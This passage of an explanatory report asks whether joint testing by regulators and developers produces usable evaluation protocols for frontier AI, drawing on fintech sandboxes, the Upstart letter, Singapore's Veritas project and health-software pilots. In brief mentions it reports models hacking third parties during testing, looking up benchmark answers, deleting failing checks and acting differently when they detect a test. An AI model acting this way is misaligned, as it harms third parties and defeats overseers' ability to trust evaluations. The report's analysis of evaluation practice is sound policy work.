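# Can joint testing by regulators and developers produce usable evaluation protocols for frontier AI models?

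## Joint testing, forbearance and what makes a protocol usable

Joint testing is a trial in which a public body and the maker of a product share access, staff, data or the design of the tests. Regulators of finance, health and aviation have run such trials with firms for years. Governments now also run them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials hope the trials will produce shared evaluation methods that people outside them can use, but it is an open question whether they do.

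Regulators and developers each have something the other lacks. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a bank's network, a tester wants access to it before release, with its refusals switched off, which only the developer can provide. By May 2026 the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Government testers are also short of money. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers have the models, engineers and computers, but they are selling a product, so their own judgment of its safety carries limited weight.

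The public partner is supposed to bring independence, but its own may be limited. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften findings the industry dislikes.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling further behind their capabilities, and he calls for public, standardised tests. Taylor set up the US centre and now runs an AI company. He wrote this after a summer in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties' systems during testing.

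### Who takes part

A regulator is a public body with legal power over an industry. It can license a firm, ban a product or impose a fine. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has no such power. Its committees of experts agree on technical specifications, and firms adopt them because customers ask for them or because contracts or laws require them.

Government AI institutes are a newer kind of body. The American one sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security,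 and work with NIST colleagues who help industry write voluntary standards. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards committees can start from. None of this lets CAISSI block a release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models under agreements with their developers. The public partner in an AI trial is therefore often not a regulator and has no rules to relax.

In other industries, regulators and firms often run joint trials in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator lets chosen firms try a product for a limited time under agreed conditions. The UK's financial regulator opened the best-known one in 2016. OECD staff acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition. OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* describes the typical sandbox as a temporary waiver of rules or flexibility in applying them, which lets officials learn about a product's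 risks and opportunities and then fit the rules to it. The definition above is slightly wider because it also covers sandboxes that offer firms advice and supervision while every rule stays in force.

### Forbearance and durable standards

Forbearance is a regulator's decision not to apply or enforce a rule against a firm, for a time or on conditions. Some scholars, such as Deacon in *Administrative Forbearance* (2016), use the word only for a power that Congress expressly gives an agency to cancel a statutory requirement in advance, for all firms or a whole category of them. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used that power in 2015. It classed broadband companies as common carriers, which automatically placed a range of duties on them, and announced at the same time that many of those duties would not apply. The statute, as quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, requires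 the FCC to forbear when it finds that enforcement is not needed to keep charges just and reasonable or to protect consumers, and that forbearance is consistent with the public interest.

Deacon's definition excludes quiet non-enforcement, as well as waivers and variances, which tend to excuse one firm because of its particular circumstances. The broader definition includes all of these, since a sandbox permission is usually an exception for one firm. It still excludes a regulator that fails to enforce the law only because it has too few inspectors. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, defines the term as "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" and distinguishes officials who will not enforce the law from those who cannot.

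As Deacon points out, an agency that formally forbears does so openly, and people can challenge its decision in court, whereas non-enforcement often stays out of public view. A published decision with reasons also gives the next firm something to cite, which it wouldn't have if an official had simply not enforced the rule.

A durable standard is a written technical method or requirement that stays in use after the trial and applies to firms that took no part in it. It can be voluntary if those firms use it, but a regulation that everyone ignores doesn't qualify.

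One trial can produce both forbearance and a durable standard. In an invented example, the law requires an inspector to check every lift brake by hand each month, and a manufacturer has a sensor that it thinks could replace the visits. The regulator grants forbearance by suspending the monthly check on 40 of the firm's lifts for a year. In return, engineers from both sides design a test in which they load the car to 125% of its rated weight, trip the brake and measure the stopping distance with a tape, repeating this twenty times. The sensor passes if it agrees with the tape to within five millimetres. The suspension ends after a year, but the regulator publishes the test and three years later accepts any manufacturer's sensor that passes, which makes the test a durable standard. If the regulator had simply renewed the suspension every year, only the original firm would have benefited.

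### What a trial can leave behind

Suspending the check on those 40 lifts gives permission to one firm, so it is the least useful result of a trial for anyone else, even though it is the most visible.

A trial also teaches the regulator's staff. The engineers who stood in the lift shaft now know how such sensors fail, and they will ask the next applicant harder questions. But this knowledge is easy to lose. ABC News reported that a new director of the US AI centre lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that his replacement resigned some months later, and that the centre stopped publishing its research. Much of what its staff learn from testing will now be lost to the centre when they leave.

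Published guidance shares this knowledge with outsiders without obliging anyone to follow it. In January 2026 NIST issued a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, which are sets of tasks that a computer marks. Its practices reflect the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US AI organisations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, based its own guide for outside testers partly on the draft.

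A binding rule may settle less than it seems to. For example, "Every lift must have a reliable brake monitor" binds all manufacturers but leaves them to argue about what "reliable" means. To settle that, they need a measurement method that others can run, in this case the overloaded lift car, the tape and the twenty repeats. American car safety has both a rule and a method. The regulator crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national standards. It can also buy any car it wants to test, which a regulator cannot do with an unreleased AI model.

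These five outputs benefit different parties for different lengths of time, and a government can truthfully call a trial a success if it produces any one of them. The measurement method is the most important output for evaluation protocols.

### When a protocol is usable

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". That covers which tasks are chosen, how prompts are worded, how testers query the model and how they score it. A protocol also has to cover which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how results are reported.

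Small choices in a protocol can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. Its expected score is 20% if the protocol allows one attempt per task, but about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds. A reader therefore learns little from a score of 89% without knowing how many attempts were allowed and how they were counted.

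A usable protocol meets five conditions:

1. Outsiders can run it.
2. Its results repeat within a stated uncertainty.
3. It measures what it claims to measure.
4. A decision depends on it.
5. Somebody maintains it.

The same conditions apply to every case below, in finance, health software, drones and AI. Outside AI, the "protocol" may be a flight test or a set of data that a firm must submit.

An outsider here means a competent tester who took no part in the trial. Outsiders need the tasks, code, settings and access to the model, but the tasks need not be public. Publishing them can ruin the test, because a model that has trained on the questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Evaluators call this contamination, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. A protocol therefore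 passes if several laboratories can obtain it under a confidentiality agreement, but not if only the original two partners can run it.

Evaluators can't expect a language model to repeat its results exactly, because its outputs vary between runs even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Two companies hosting the same model may also serve it with materially different capabilities, as the Network's guide warns. This is why results need a stated uncertainty. If a model solves 60% of 200 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% range is then roughly 53% to 67%. A second laboratory that draws 200 fresh tasks and gets 56% has repeated the result. If it gets 40%, the two laboratories probably did something differently and should find out what. NIST's *Expanding the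 AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announces a publication devoted to the statistics of benchmark results.

Laboratories can agree on a result without having measured the right thing. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may not be much help to a novice in a laboratory, so its exam score is weak evidence of how much it would help. Models also find loopholes, and the Network's list includes looking up benchmark answers online and deleting the checks that a program keeps failing. Some models behave differently when the input contains signs of a test. Automation also biases evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark. Older sciences have faced similar problems, and RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) borrows practices from fields including psychology, economics and biology to deal with them.

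A decision depends on a protocol when a regulator, developer or buyer has said beforehand what they will do differently if the score is high. Good technique does not create that commitment, and the Network excludes the interpretation of results from its guide.

The reverse also happens, where a test has consequences but no outsider can check it. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, has security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. When a model crosses the threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch errors, and proposes assessors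 from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. The proposal would let more people check the test without making it public, which looks like the most one could ask of a classified protocol.

Attaching consequences to a score also makes it less meaningful, because the more a decision depends on it, the more a developer gains by training towards the test. Protocols need maintenance for this reason and because of saturation, the point at which the best models all score so highly that the test no longer separates them. A maintainer replaces leaked or exhausted tasks, repairs scoring errors and numbers each version so that people know which results are comparable. A test of frontier models therefore needs permanent staff and a budget, whereas the lift test might serve for decades with little attention because brakes change slowly.

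### Did the trial cause the standard?

A standard can follow a trial without resulting from it. In the lift example, insurers may have started drafting the same brake test before the trial began. Sensors may have become so cheap and accurate that regulators everywhere were about to accept them. Or the regulator may have already decided to write a standard and set up the trial to win support for it, in which case the plan for the standard led to the trial.

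Regulators' choice of who enters a trial makes matters worse. If they choose products that are already close to approval, standards will tend to follow trials even when the trials contribute little. Sandboxes are also small programmes in which relatively few firms receive personalised advice, assistance and monitoring, according to VoxEU. A product that does well in one may owe much of its success to this attention, and a standard based on its results may suit ordinary firms badly.

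A controlled comparison would help. CRI's *Regulators’ Experimentation Toolkit*, a guide for Canadian regulators, gives the example of systematically comparing how alternative disclosure requirements perform. That design can show which requirement works better, but not whether the standard would have appeared without a trial. Nobody randomly assigns some industries to hold trials and others not to.

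The remaining evidence is mostly documentary. The best kind is a specific number or procedure that first appears in the records of a trial and later in the standard. An official statement that the trial informed the standard is weaker evidence, since agencies like to show that their programmes succeeded. The fact that the standard came after the trial proves very little by itself. If another country reached the same standard without a trial, that counts against the trial's importance.

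NIST credits its draft of AI 800-2 both to its centre's work with AI companies and to measurement research at NIST and elsewhere, without separating the two. Joint testing therefore contributed something, but NIST's account does not show which practices would be missing without it.

It is just as easy to mistake a useful trial for a failure because it produced no standard. The regulator may have learned that the product was unsafe or that the old rule was adequate, and acting on either lesson may leave very little written record.

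## Financial technology: what sandboxes produced

The regulatory sandbox began in British finance, where the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed one in 2015 and took its first applications in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). The EU's AI Act now requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

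The FCA's original proposal, *Regulatory sandbox*, described a "safe space" where firms could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". In practice, the FCA seems to have suspended few rules.

### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria for applicants. The product had to be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm had to carry out or support financial business in the UK, need a sandbox test, and be ready to start one. Being ready included having a developed test plan with clear acceptance criteria, according to Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues' *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020).

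At first, the FCA admitted firms in cohorts, with two six-month test periods a year. It now takes applications at any time. Each firm in the early cohorts had a case officer, who helped design the test and brought in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA.

One early test involved a firm that offered to sell people's homes within 90 days, or else lend them 95% of the property's market value without interest. A run of slow sales could have left the firm unable to make these loans, so the FCA made it hold more capital than the regulations required. The firm measured demand, customers' satisfaction and whether it sold homes on time. Demand exceeded the firm's expectations, and it tried different prices in response to customers' comments. The FCA did not report how often the firm met the 90-day deadline, which is probably what a competitor or a consumer group would most want to know.

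Other safeguards also depended on the product. The FCA often required firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Most firms offering automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check the algorithm's recommendations.

Every firm also needed an exit plan so that it could close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan when too few customers signed up. At the end of the test, each firm gave the FCA a report on its results and next steps. Participants broadly supported the scheme but wanted more clarity about the point of exit, according to Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018).

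The FCA could not remove every obstacle. Nine of the 50 firms it accepted in the first year never ran a test, some because they could not secure the partners they needed. Banks refused accounts to several others, especially firms that used distributed ledgers (the technology behind Bitcoin) or wanted to handle payments.

### How much of it was forbearance

The FCA had four legal tools for these tests.

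- A restricted authorisation is a licence with limits. Most financial businesses need the FCA's authorisation, even to test a product on a small number of customers. In the sandbox, the FCA set requirements in proportion to the test and capped the firm's business at the volume in its test plan.
- Individual guidance is the FCA's explanation of how its rules apply to one firm's product. The rules stay as they are, but the firm knows where it stands.
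- A waiver removes or modifies one of the FCA's own rules for one firm. The FCA can't use it to set aside an Act of Parliament.
- A no-enforcement-action letter is a promise not to act against the firm over the test, provided that it keeps to the agreed terms. It binds only the FCA, so a customer can still sue.

Waivers and no-enforcement-action letters are clearly forbearance, and guidance is not. Restricted authorisation is harder to classify because it makes entry easier but still puts the firm under supervision.

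The FCA reported that restricted authorisation was the sandbox tool it used most often, and that the vast majority of the start-ups it accepted needed this authorisation. It did not report how often it used the other tools, so the share of tests that involved forbearance is unknown.

The FCA's sandbox probably gave firms little regulatory relief. Firms still had to meet the conditions for authorisation, and some could not. Several start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests but failed to meet the initial requirements for an insurer. Their alternative was to become intermediaries and find an established insurer to carry the risk. Firms that wanted to run trading venues had similar trouble because they needed substantial capital and stress-tested systems. The FCA either would not relax these requirements or, where legislation set them, could not.

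### Who got in

In May 2026 the FCA answered a freedom-of-information request with figures going back to 2016, published as *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025*. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Applications received | Applications accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
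| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table omits the FCA's row for April 2023 to March 2024 (43 received, 4 accepted) because nine of those months are also in the 2023 row.

"Accepted" may not mean the same thing in every row. The FCA adds an accepted firm to its public list only once the firm begins testing, and some recent applications were still awaiting a decision, so the low recent rates may partly reflect delays. The early rows also differ from other counts. The disclosure gives 55 acceptances for the first two cohorts, but in 2017 the FCA reported 50 accepted and 41 testing. For the first five cohorts, the disclosure gives 131, while Cornelli and colleagues counted 118 firms and Hellmann and colleagues counted 111.

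The figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the sandbox and a separate advice service received 194 applications that year. About 95 of them were for the sandbox, which accepted 13%. The disclosure's figure of 142 covers April 2025 to March 2026. Either the first quarter of 2026 was unusually busy or the two documents count applications differently.

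By any of these counts, the FCA rejected most applicants. It often rejects products that have become conventional, such as "buy now, pay later" loans, which makes sense for a scheme meant to support innovation. But as a result, the FCA mostly admits a type of product while few firms sell it, and a common test becomes more useful once many firms do.

### What the tests measured

The first tests were mostly commercial experiments. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. A large firm and a technology company tested a savings product, and its users saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of similar customers. Around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort then changed their business model significantly.

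These results were useful to the firms, but each firm had chosen its own question and measure. The FCA judged the year largely by how the participants fared. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment during or after the test.

The checks on automated advice came closest to an evaluation protocol. A qualified adviser checked each recommendation and could amend it before the customer acted, so the share amended would have been a natural score. Other firms could have run the same test with a set of standard customers and an agreed pass mark. But the FCA published no amendment rates, sample sizes or pass mark. Its *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, describes a more recent trial of automated advice, by Count Finance, as a way to explore the risks and safeguards.

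The FCA said in 2017 that it would use what it learned in policymaking, but it didn't name a rule that had changed as a result. It has since moved towards trials with a clearer purpose. A group of firms is testing stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, while the FCA brings in a new regime for cryptoassets. The FCA plans more group tests because they produce "comparable evidence on how policy proposals work in practice". Such tests are more useful for writing a standard than 40 unrelated experiments. But the FCA had planned the cryptoasset regime before the stablecoin trial, so the trial can at most have shaped its details.

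### What the funding studies found

The best evidence about the sandbox's effects concerns how much capital firms raised. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2024) uses data on the capital raised by UK financial technology firms between early 2014 and mid-2019, including the firms in the sandbox's first five cohorts.

Because the FCA chose firms it thought promising, simply comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox would mislead. The researchers therefore compared firms that entered at different times. While the first cohort was in the sandbox, firms that would later join the fourth could serve as a comparison group. If firms pulled ahead only after they entered, the sandbox is a plausible cause.

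Before entering the sandbox, early and late entrants followed similar trends. Over the two years after entry, firms raised 14% to 15% more capital than those still waiting to enter, a difference of about $700,000. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms, so a firm with a 10% chance would go to 15%. As a second check, the researchers compared participants with outside firms of similar age, industry and location whose chief executives were of the same gender, and again found an increase of about 15%. The later version of the study also found positive effects on firms' survival and patenting.

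The researchers think entering a sandbox helped firms partly by signalling their quality to investors. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors find hard to judge, and entry attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Advice probably mattered too, since firms gained less when their chief executive had a background in financial law.

The timing suggests that investors responded to admission rather than test results. According to the 2020 version, the effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and was small and statistically insignificant after four quarters. A test lasted about six months, so much of the money arrived before the firm had written its final report.

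Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They matched participants with other fast-growing start-ups from the same industry and founding year, leaving 38 pairs for the fundraising analysis. Participants were more likely to raise capital than their matches, but no more likely after entering the sandbox than before. The researchers concluded that the FCA had picked better firms and found no evidence that taking part improved them. They found a similar result when they compared early entrants with late ones, much as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

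The small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Before entry, participants in this sample raised capital in 19.6% of quarters, so the increase of half that Cornelli and colleagues found would be almost 10 percentage points here. Hellmann and colleagues estimated a fall of 1.4 points, and their published statistics imply a 95% range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Their data therefore count against an increase that large, at least among these 38 firms. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from how each team's statistical model treats characteristics such as a firm's age.

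Hellmann and colleagues also looked for spillovers, meaning effects on firms that stayed outside the sandbox. After a company entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money after four quarters. They call this strong evidence, but it looks more moderate because they tested several quarters and one of these three results was significant only at the 10% level. More firms may also have entered the sandbox from industries that were already about to boom.

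Between them, the two studies measured capital, survival, patents, company size and the arrival of new firms, but not standards. A sandbox could improve all of these outcomes without producing a written test method. Hellmann and colleagues describe one way a method could spread. A crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. But they use this example to illustrate how firms copy regulatory solutions, and do not trace it to a sandbox test.

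### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart is an American company whose model helps banks decide who gets a loan and at what price, using AI and data that traditional credit scoring leaves out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and a lender can face legal trouble for using a variable that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without justification. Upstart in effect lacked an evaluation protocol for this. It told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that it did not know how much analysis would be enough to rule out such discrimination, according to Mondaq's *CFPB issues no-action letter to lending platform's AI-driven underwriting model*.

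In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, in which staff wrote that they had "no intention to recommend" action over Upstart's model as the company had described it in a confidential compliance plan, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. Upstart received a second letter in November 2020, with a three-year term. This time the bureau itself agreed not to make findings or bring cases against Upstart under the credit discrimination law, or under its own powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020).

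In return, Upstart agreed to more testing and reporting under a Model Risk Assessment Plan. It had to test the model periodically for adverse effects on particular groups and for how accurately it predicted repayment in each group, and look for alternative models that would discriminate less. The plan was a sensible outline for a fairness test, but parts of it were confidential.

Upstart reported that its model gave historically underserved groups higher approval rates and lower interest rates than traditional models did. Upstart benefited from the letter, and an outsider would need the comparison model and the data to check its claim. The model was already in wide use in 2021, when Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans with it, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

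The arrangement broke down when Upstart wanted to change the model. The letter required Upstart to notify the bureau before making significant changes, and on 13 April 2022 the company gave notice that it would add many new variables. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) reported that Upstart then asked to end the letter early, saying that it needed to keep its models accurate during rapid economic change. The bureau ended the letter on 8 June.

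In its order, the bureau said it had not endorsed the model or done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law. It worried that the public might take the letter as an endorsement, so keeping the letter in force would have required more rigorous monitoring, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). After almost five years, Upstart's original question about how much analysis was enough still had no public answer. Banking Dive reported that the company promised to keep testing every loan application for fairness and to test model updates in advance. Another lender could not have adopted the full plan, because part of it was secret, and Upstart had needed to update its model faster than the bureau could review it.

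### Singapore's Veritas project

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked on a similar problem without suspending any rules. It had published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for firms that use AI, but a bank could agree with all of them and still not know how to check a credit model against them. MAS and a group of firms called the Veritas Consortium set out to write methods for doing this.

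The Veritas consortium started with fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing, and finished that phase by January 2021, according to Corneille (2021) in *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*. In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, published five white papers and an open-source toolkit. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022) outlines the fairness method, in which a firm defines what fairness should mean for its system, identifies the personal attributes that matter, and looks for unintended bias.

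The first of these steps can decide the result. Suppose a bank's model reviews 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and approves 60 from the first and 45 from the second. If the bank defines fairness as equal approval rates, the model fails because the rates differ by 15 percentage points. Now suppose 75 applicants in the first group and 56 in the second would repay a loan, and the model approved 54 and 40 of them. The approval rates among applicants who would repay are then 72% in the first group and 71% in the second. If the bank defines fairness as equal approval rates among these applicants, the same model passes.

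A shared method therefore doesn't guarantee comparable results. Two banks can follow it, choose different definitions of fairness, and each report that its model is fair. Publishing the method at least lets readers see which definition a bank used, if the bank discloses it.

Version 2.0 of the toolkit improved the fairness method and added methods for the other three principles. By then the consortium had 31 members, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*. In mid-2023 MAS launched a successor, Project MindForge, to deal with generative AI. On 20 March 2026 MAS announced an AI risk management toolkit from this project. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reported that the toolkit includes an operational handbook and also covers AI agents. MAS developed it with 24 banks, insurers and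 capital markets firms, according to East & Partners' *MAS Unveils Industry Toolkit to Strengthen AI Risk Management* (2026).

It is much harder to establish who uses any of this. The figures of 27, 31 and 24 count contributors, and a firm can help write a toolkit without running it on its own models. There is no good public evidence of how many firms outside the consortium use the Veritas code. Firms have a reason to take the new handbook seriously, since MAS has warned boards and senior executives that it will hold them accountable for overseeing AI risks.

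Veritas produced written methods and code that outsiders can obtain, so it is more useful to other firms than the Upstart letter was. It is also unusually clear that the documents came from the joint work, because the consortium wrote them. They can become a durable standard only if other firms use them, and that use remains unproven.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA has since started joint trials specifically for AI. Before launching them, it asked for comments and received 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. A-Team Insight's *From Sandbox to Scale-Up* (2025) reports that respondents complained that AI projects often stalled at the prototype stage because firms did not know what the regulator expected and had no clear benchmarks for fairness, safety and robustness. Some asked for standardised benchmarks and anonymised case studies.

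The FCA now runs two programmes. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms that are still experimenting, and gives them computing power, data and tools through a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. It received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17%, or about 22. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system with real customers or in real markets. They get help from FCA staff and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems.

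AI Live Testing has three phases, according to Reg-Monitoring's *Live Updates*, an automated digest of regulatory news: discovery, a check of the firm's evaluation framework, and quantitative and qualitative testing of the system itself. Applicants should document the model, its intended use and risks, and the arrangements for human oversight, evaluation and control, so the testing covers the whole system, including the people who supervise it.

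The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each and started work with the first in October 2025. The seven participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and many of their applications concerned retail services such as debt resolution and financial advice, according to the FCA. The second cohort began testing in April 2026, with eight firms including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include AI agents that make payments and systems that detect money laundering (FCA, 2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both cohorts, so the total is 14 different firms.

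The FCA promised an evaluation report after about twelve months and plans to publish it in the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort finishes. As of early December 2026, the report had not appeared.

Other documents have come out first. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from both programmes, ordinary supervision and contact with industry. It is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). But lawyers expect supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 companies, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported. In November the FCA (2026) launched a platform that collects real examples of AI use in finance.

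Examples of good practice give firms part of what they asked for in 2025. A bank can learn from them what a sensible monitoring arrangement looks like, but a benchmark for robustness would need a full evaluation protocol. Advai and the 14 firms may well have worked out protocols for individual systems, and the evaluation report could publish them. The FCA has said it will rely on existing rules rather than add new ones for AI, so any method from the programme will probably reach other firms as guidance.

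## Health software and devices: what pilot programmes produced

Medical regulators usually assess one version of a product before patients use it. That suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but a software company can change its product every week. Upstart's letter ended over a similar problem, a changing model. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began exploring whether it could assess the company and rely less on reviewing each product.

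### Precertification

Under its Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA planned to assess how a company builds, tests and maintains software, and to give companies that did well a shorter review of their new products. It might require no review before release for some products, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) explains. In return, companies would monitor how their software performed in real use.

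Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because of a law on government paperwork. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), notes that an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before collecting identical information from ten or more people or organisations.

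Appraisers looked for product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, responsibility for cybersecurity, and a "proactive culture". They met engineers, clinicians, customer service staff and others, and asked what each company measured about its own work. The FDA learned more from these measurements than from the companies' written procedures.

The measurements were hard to compare. The FDA collected more than 250 from the companies, public comments and published research, and many overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. It sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a faulty update). One common measure was defect density, the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. A company that confirmed 120 defects in a program of 60,000 lines would have a density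 of 2. If it counted only the 30 defects found after release, the density would fall to 0.5, even though the program would be no safer.

Some of the published formulas wouldn't work as scores. The "deployment failure rate" is the number of failed releases in 30 days, regardless of how many releases the company made. A company with 3 failures in 60 releases (5%) would therefore look worse than one with 1 failure in 2 (50%). The FDA offered the formulas as examples of what companies do, without target values or acceptable ranges. They are useful as ideas for an evaluation protocol, but nobody could use them to pass or fail a company.

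The FDA tested the appraisals on applications it had already reviewed and on new ones. For the reviewed applications, its staff asked whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. They concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report they could examine. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, particularly for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

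The live test used applications through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Staff gave each product an ordinary review and compared the result with a mock application based on the appraisal and a streamlined review. Only the ordinary review affected whether the product could go on sale, so companies still had to meet the usual requirements. This was a sensible design because staff could check the mock review against a real decision, and a mistake in it couldn't harm a patient. But companies put forward few suitable products, and the FDA's final report gives no figure for how often the two reviews agreed.

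### Why the FDA stopped

When the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022, it said the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". At least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal power and felt vindicated, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

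The pilot faced legal obstacles. The FDA could formally apply the Pre-Cert approach only to De Novo applications, and the nine participating companies submitted few of those. A De Novo decision also creates "special controls", which are requirements for every later device that is substantially equivalent to the first. If the FDA had written Pre-Cert conditions into a decision, it would have imposed them on companies that had not joined the pilot. The FDA also couldn't demand information that the law did not already require. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but staff struggled to turn it into consistent, repeatable methods.

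New powers would have helped with the small sample and the uneven data but would not have fixed the measures. The FDA chose not to set criteria before the first appraisals because it wanted to stay flexible, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. The agency acknowledged that routine appraisals would need criteria defined in advance and specially trained teams.

The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Company assessments have this limit whatever the law permits, because a well-run company can still release an algorithm that misreads images from one brand of scanner. Only testing the algorithm would reveal the error.

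The pilot also did not test its main assumption, that companies with good, consistently applied processes make safe and effective software. To test it, the FDA would have needed some companies with good processes and some with bad ones, and records of how their products later performed. It had nine companies, in a programme meant for firms with a strong record of quality. One of the nine, Pear Therapeutics, went bankrupt in 2023, which points to another weakness in a scheme that depends on companies to monitor their products after release.

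### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024. The agency takes a few products at a time and looks for places where the existing rules don't fit them. It accepted 4 of 36 applicants (11%) for the pilot and 7 of 51 (14%) for Phase 2, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026).

Each of the four pilot companies worked on a different question:

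- Automedica's software answers clinicians' questions using published medical guidelines. Its case was about detecting errors in generated text, often called hallucinations.
- OncoFlow helps clinicians plan cancer care, and its case examined how well an AI system must explain its recommendations.
- Philips worked on software that helps to write radiology reports. The question was whether artificial patient data could help to validate it.
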